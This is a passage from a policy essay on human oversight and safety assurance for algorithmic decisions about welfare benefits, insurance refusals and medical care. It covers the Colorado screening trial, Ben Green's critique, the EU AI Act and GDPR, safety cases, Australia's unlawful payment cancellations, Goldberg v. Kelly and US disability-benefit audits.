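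This supports combining people and software because each had something the other lacked. The algorithm could summarise years of records, but it didn't use the new allegation. A child with a long history might score 20 even if the latest caller described nothing that legally counted as abuse. The workers could recognise this and also consider whether another investigation would help.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires investigations of some children with low scores. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than the teams with access to it. Under realistic assumptions it did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the algorithm alone would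 also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families, without clearly reducing harm further.

So the experiment is much better evidence that an algorithm can improve human decisions than that human review can improve automated ones, because the software never made a decision for the teams to approve. The workers also had most of what a reviewer needs, including independent information, training and the freedom to disagree. An insurer's doctor who sees only a drafted refusal and has a minute to sign it works under very different conditions.

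### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and finds two main flaws. The first is that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The second is that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency that might otherwise have to abandon a risky system can promise that a human will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

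Green still sees the problem in practice. He told the Financial Times in 2025 that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule", according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

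The Colorado workers used an algorithm well, and the dermatologists corrected far more errors than they introduced. Someone could cite these results to argue that Green is too pessimistic about people, but they don't refute him, because he asks for this kind of evidence. They show that some forms of oversight would pass his test, while the mammography experiment suggests that others would fail.

Another reply is that a poor reviewer is better than none. A reviewer who catches only 20% of 5,000 errors spares 1,000 people a wrongful decision, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes people from the process. This is a good argument for keeping reviewers in a system that will run anyway. It fails if the promise of review persuades the government to adopt the system, because the 4,000 remaining errors are then partly a result of that promise.

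Critics could also say that Green's approach is slow and expensive, and that people may die while an agency gathers evidence for a system that would have helped them. The delay is a real drawback for a tool that detects cancer, but much less of a concern for software that stops benefits, since an agency can usually keep paying people during the test.

I think Green's objection is right for policies that merely require a human to be involved. A policy that required agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, and to stop using the system if the reviewers catch too few, would address much of his objection.

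### Legal duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to trained, competent staff with enough authority. These duties are not due to apply until late 2027.

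The Act therefore covers reviewers' competence and authority, but it doesn't specify how long they should spend on each case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present. An agency might comply even if nobody looks at most decisions before they take effect. The Act also calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough.

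Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The right covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by machine learning. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. People can still demand human intervention and contest the result when a decision relies on a contract or consent, and a law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

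The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might avoid it by having someone approve every output. European regulators say token approval doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits program whose recommendations staff almost always follow.

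Some American states regulate refusals of care more specifically. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also requires insurers' software to use information about the patient's own circumstances, not only data about groups. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires an insurer's medical director to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

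These laws come closest to guaranteeing review before a decision takes effect, but they don't cover welfare payments, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules already require a physician or another suitable professional to review those plans' medical refusals, but the lawsuit over nH Predict arose despite them. Regulators can check for a doctor's signature much more easily than they can check whether the doctor had the time and freedom to disagree.

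## Safety assurance before and after deployment

Human review is only one protection, and an agency needs to judge whether its protections together are good enough. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one, stating what they claim, what could go wrong, what prevents it, and how they know the prevention works.

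### A safety case for software that stops benefits

Suppose an agency wants software to stop unemployment benefit when a claimant's recorded earnings are too high or they have missed too many appointments. A testable safety claim would be that the agency will stop no payment until a trained officer has spoken to the claimant, and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its decisions to stop payment will be legally wrong. Claiming only that the system is "safe and fair" would be useless, because nobody could test it.

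The main hazards are a lack of food or medicine. The table lists four ways the system could expose someone to them.

| What could go wrong | Control | Evidence that the control works | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong, and show another person's earnings | An officer goes through the figures with the claimant first | Officers catch most of the wrong records that testers plant | Some claimants will agree to a figure they don't understand |
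| The code is wrong, and counts the same earnings twice | A separate team writes a second program to recalculate each case | The two programs agree on thousands of difficult cases | Both teams may misread the same instruction |
| The rule is wrong, and doesn't match the law | Lawyers trace each rule to the legislation, and do so again when either changes | The program passes tests that lawyers wrote from the legislation alone | A court may interpret the law differently |
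| The decision is right, but the claimant has no other money | The officer asks about food, medicine and savings, and can make an emergency payment | Staff phone a random sample of people two weeks later | The people in most trouble may not answer |

To support the figure of 1 in 1,000, independent lawyers could check a random sample of the software's proposed decisions before launch. If exactly 1 in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 cases would be

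0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%.

The agency therefore needs about 3,000 checks without a single error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A sample of 100 with no errors would be weak evidence, since it would occur more than a third of the time even if 1 in 100 decisions were wrong. If the agency stops 50,000 payments a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 50 wrongful decisions, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

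The third row describes a failure in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, whose software kept cancelling payments automatically after parliament had let officers choose whether to cancel them. A lawyer could have written a simple test from the law's new wording, such as a case in which an officer finds no reasonable excuse but decides against cancelling the payment. The software would have failed this test because it had no step for that decision.

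The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office advises agencies to base their tests on the legislation and repeat them after every modification. Services Australia, the benefits agency, had a quality check for decisions that the law didn't support, but the Ombudsman thought it unlikely to have caught these decisions because the agency assumed that the law supported them. A safety case therefore needs approval from someone who doesn't share the designers' assumptions and has the power to refuse it. It also needs a new approval when the law changes, even if the software hasn't.

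### What each stage can catch and miss

Risk analysis should begin before anyone writes code. A team goes through each step of the process and asks how it could hurt somebody, such as a claimant who is in hospital when a letter arrives. Asking this would have exposed the danger in Michigan's rule that treated a claimant's failure to reply as evidence of fraud. But the analysis won't cover dangers that the team overlooks or leaves out, as the maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine apparently did with programming errors.

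Testers can then run the software on past cases from people like those it will affect. Testing Robodebt's income averaging on students and casual workers would have revealed false debts immediately. Testers need to report results for such groups separately. Suppose 100 of 5,000 test cases involve casual workers, and the software gets 10% of those cases wrong but only 0.5% of the others. The overall error rate is about 0.7%, which hides the problem. Even a well-chosen set of past cases can't show how people will respond to a new letter or website.

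In a silent trial, the software processes live cases while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its output. Researchers compare the results later. They might discover that payroll records arrive two weeks late, or that the software misreads images from a hospital's new scanner. The trial can't reveal automation bias, because staff don't see the advice that might sway them.

A staged release, which starts with a few offices or hospital wards, can reveal practical problems, such as a helpline that gets more calls than its staff can answer. It will probably miss rare harms. If a system causes one death in every 50,000 cases, a pilot with 5,000 cases has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Officials can also ignore what a pilot shows. Most people in Robodebt's 2015 pilot didn't respond, and the government expanded the scheme anyway. Agencies can make bad results harder to ignore by publishing,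 before the pilot starts, which results would stop the rollout.

Once the system is running, monitoring can catch a sudden change, such as a jump in refusals after a software update. It is much worse at catching an error that doesn't alter the monitored figures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations in Australia over about 27 months, roughly 36 a month. A chart of monthly cancellations might have shown nothing unusual in April 2022, because the software kept applying the same rules after the law changed. Checking a random sample of cancellations against the law would have been more useful.

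Incident reports depend on somebody noticing harm and connecting it with the system. A nurse is likely to report an infusion pump that stops in front of her, but if a man goes hungry at home, he and his doctor may not know that software played a part. Services Australia set up a team in 2021 to investigate cases in which customers had suffered badly. The Ombudsman doubted the team would have found the unlawful cancellations, again because staff believed the cancellations were lawful.

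The last protection is the power to stop the system, which limits the damage only once someone knows about the fault. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations after outside lawyers first raised the problem. At a steady 36 a month, about 350 cancellations would have happened in that time. Whoever has the power to stop a system also needs a list of everything it can do to people, so that a pause doesn't miss anything. The department's pause didn't cover cancellations under a different section of the law, which continued until September 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under that section.

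### Continuing payment or care until someone has reviewed the case

A fail-safe design leaves people in the least dangerous position when something goes wrong. An insulin pump that loses its sensor signal can return to a preset background dose, and a hospital whose scan-sorting software crashes can read scans in order of arrival. If a benefit or course of treatment has already started, the safest default is usually to continue it until a person reviews the case.

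A welfare payment should go out if nobody acts, whether because a letter got lost or because an officer is ill. An agency can't keep paying someone who never replies, since they may have moved abroad or died, but it can send a person to the address before it stops the money. The Ombudsman's second report on the Australian system proposed a weaker protection, giving people time, ideally five days, to get in touch before an automatic suspension. Someone who spent a week in hospital could still lose their payment.

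American courts have required a version of this default for welfare since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Under the procedure challenged in that case, New York City's welfare officials could stop a person's aid first and hold a full hearing later. Before stopping it, they gave the person seven days to request a review by a senior official. The person could submit a written statement but couldn't speak to that official. State rules required a full hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12, but the state's side conceded that it didn't meet those limits.

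The court ruled by five votes to three that the agency must hold the hearing before it stops aid. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". He added that people who are struggling to find food are less able to fight the decision. The hearing can be informal, but the agency must tell people its reasons in time for them to respond. They must be able to speak to an impartial decision-maker, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer at their own expense. A letter stating only that a computer had found a discrepancy would fall far short of these requirements.

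The ruling covers people who already receive welfare, so it doesn't help a new applicant whom software wrongly refuses. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court also declined to extend it to disability insurance, reasoning that people qualify through their work record rather than poverty and so may have other money to live on.

Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Goldberg* predicted that if officials couldn't easily stop aid, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before granting it, leaving many destitute while they waited. This is a serious objection, because an agency could protect its current claimants at the expense of new ones. It can reduce this danger by making provisional payments to new claimants, as Britain does with Universal Credit advances, but these payments also increase the amount paid to people who turn out not to qualify.

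### The cost of wrongly continued payments

The US Social Security Administration has unusually good figures on this cost. When it decides that someone's health has improved enough to end their disability benefit, the person can ask to keep receiving it during the first two stages of appeal. If they lose the appeal, they owe that money back.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation During the Appeals Process for Medical Cessations* (2017) covers 61,488 people whose appeals reached a judge between October 2013 and July 2016. The judges upheld the decision to end benefits for about 80% of them. The agency had paid those people an estimated $682.5 million during their appeals. That leaves 12,261 people for whom the judges did not uphold the decision. The cost of protecting them was therefore roughly

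$682.5 million ÷ 12,261 ≈ $56,000 each.

This is only a rough guide, because some of the 12,261 may not have asked for continued payments. The protection could also cost less. The appeals took more than two years on average, and the auditors estimated that meeting the agency's own target of 394 days would have saved about $336 million, bringing the cost per person to about $28,000. An agency could reduce spending on continued payments by hiring more people to decide appeals.

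By August 2016 the agency had collected only 2 to 4% of the money, although it was still pursuing much of the rest. The judges in *Goldberg* had expected recovery to be difficult, since people on welfare rarely have anything to repay with. Collection can also cost more than it brings in. Auditors estimated that the agency spent $4.6 million on recovering nearly 16,000 small overpayments of various kinds, worth about $2.6 million in total, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Wasted Money Chasing Small Overpayments, Watchdog Finds* (2026).

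The prospect of a debt may also deter people from asking for continued payments, including people who would win their appeals. The agency can waive the debt if the person appealed in good faith. Promising the waiver in advance would make the protection more useful, but would also give people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal.

In a later audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation for Disability Beneficiaries* (2023) estimates that about 20,000 people who asked for their payments to continue during an appeal were underpaid by almost $298 million in total, or about $15,000 each. People had to return a paper form, normally within 15 working days, and an employee then had to start the payments. One man sent everything on time, but an employee's mistake deprived him and his child of more than $17,000 during his appeal.

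So the law provided for continued payment, but in practice payments stopped unless somebody acted. A better design would continue them automatically once an appeal arrives, unless the claimant asks the agency to stop. This would cost more, and in the four years audited the agency had already paid about $2.7 billion to people who later lost their appeals.

### Duties for medical devices, insurers and benefits agencies

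Regulators generally demand more evidence for medical devices than for software that decides who gets treatment or money. The table gives the main duties.

| System | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device, United States | For most AI devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale | Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, and 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
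| Medical device, European Union | An independent body assesses all but the lowest-risk devices | Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 to report a death |
| Health IT system, England | The supplier and the health-care organisation each write a safety case, which a trained clinician approves | Both must keep their record of hazards up to date |
| Health insurer's tool, United States | No general federal duty to prove that the tool is accurate | Medicare Advantage insurers must give specific reasons for refusals and publish figures on them |
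| Benefit system, United States | White House guidance from 2025 tells federal agencies to test AI that has a major effect on people, but it doesn't bind the states | Medicaid must usually continue existing cover if the person appeals before it ends |

England's rules for health IT are the closest model for a benefits agency. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, apply even to health IT that doesn't count as a medical device. They require a hospital to consider its own staff and patients as well as the supplier's tests. Their weakness is that no regulator has to approve the safety case before the system goes live.

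American rules on insurers mostly concern individual decisions. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to answer ordinary approval requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. This should reduce harm from delay, but a fast answer can still be wrong. Insurers don't have to run a silent trial of their software or measure how many refusals are mistaken.

Medical-device law applies to software based on what it is for, not how much harm it could do, so some dangerous software isn't covered. For example, a program that calculates an insulin dose is a medical device, but one that ends someone's insurance cover for insulin usually isn't, even though either could leave a person without the drug. A 2016 US law excludes some administrative software for health-care facilities, including programs for "determination of health benefit eligibility".

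The same law excludes some software that advises doctors, as long as it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and a doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exclusion makes sense when the doctor has time for that review. The experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often accept bad advice even when they could check it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will close part of this gap, but later than planned. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The original date for stand-alone systems was August 2026.

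The stand-alone group includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and AI that sorts emergency patients. It also covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's tool for refusing treatment. Providers will have to manage risks, keep records, test their systems and monitor them in use. A provider may declare that a listed system isn't high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Paul, Weiss notes that this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so a model that scores claimants for fraud shouldn't qualify.

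A fixed-rule program like Robodebt probably falls outside the Act because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. It isn't a medical device either, so such a program could cut off thousands of people's income without being covered by either set of rules.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can also keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This exemption spares companies from redoing finished work, but it could also discourage them from making major safety improvements.

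Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and 2 days for a widespread breach of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The start date of this duty is less clear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that dates the amendments don't address remain the same. The amendments postponed the chapter on high-risk systems. The reporting duty is in another chapter, so it may formally apply already. But the provisions that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so in practice providers probably have nothing to report under this duty before then.

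Even then, the reports may miss many of the deaths that follow from benefit decisions. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that the threshold for a serious incident will be hard to apply uniformly. Also, if a claimant dies four months after losing her benefit, the software's provider is unlikely to know unless the agency investigates and tells it.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. To get compensation, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury or medically recognised harm to mental health.

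A patient can find it very difficult to prove a defect in complex software. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

This should be much more help to someone injured by a faulty insulin pump than to someone whose benefit stops. Lost income alone doesn't count as damage under the directive. A benefits agency that writes software for its own use may not be supplying a product commercially. If the program correctly applies a harsh law, the family's complaint is with the law rather than a defective product.

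### Is assurance just paperwork?

Critics of safety cases say that they often become paperwork. The best-known example involves a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a software safety engineer, has made the related criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

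Australia's benefits system is also evidence for the critics' view. The two agencies had risk frameworks, staff training, software tests and quality checks, but none revealed that the cancellations were unlawful. Outsiders found the main problems. External lawyers noticed the legal error, and consultants at Deloitte later found that the computer system was unstable and that its logic didn't match the law.

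An agency can ask for evidence that could prove it wrong. For example, it can plant errors for reviewers to find, have lawyers write tests from the legislation, and pay outsiders to look for failures. These checks are harder to turn into a formality because the agency can't choose the results, though they still achieve little if managers ignore the findings.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases themselves save lives. Industries usually adopt them after a disaster, along with new equipment, training and inspections, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes. The evidence for individual protections is better. For example, the Therac-20 had the same software fault that killed patients treated with the Therac-25, but its independent circuits prevented overdoses.

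### Is assurance too slow?

The other main criticism is that assurance delays useful tools. The Taiwanese trial tested software that alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. If its estimate of the lives saved is right, and a hospital that treats 20,000 similar patients a year spends six months on extra checks, about 70 patients would die whom the software could have saved.

This is a strong argument against slow paperwork, but a weaker one against testing. Without a trial, the hospital wouldn't know whether the software saved anyone. The hospital can also collect evidence while it introduces the software. Most hospitals can't train every ward at once, so they could introduce the software to wards in random order and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting.

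Delay does much less harm when the software's purpose is to stop payments. Claimants keep their money in the meantime, and the agency loses whatever it would have saved. Governments also seem able to impose conditions on benefits without letting software cancel them. A review compared Australia's system with those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and found that none of the other four relied on high levels of automation, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*. They mostly used automation for analysis rather than enforcement. This doesn't show that claimants in those countries suffer less harm.

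Adding protections afterwards is also expensive. The Australian government set aside A$44 million to fix its system, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). That is about 50 times what it had repaid to the 964 people by December 2025, though the money should also protect many other claimants from wrongly losing their income.
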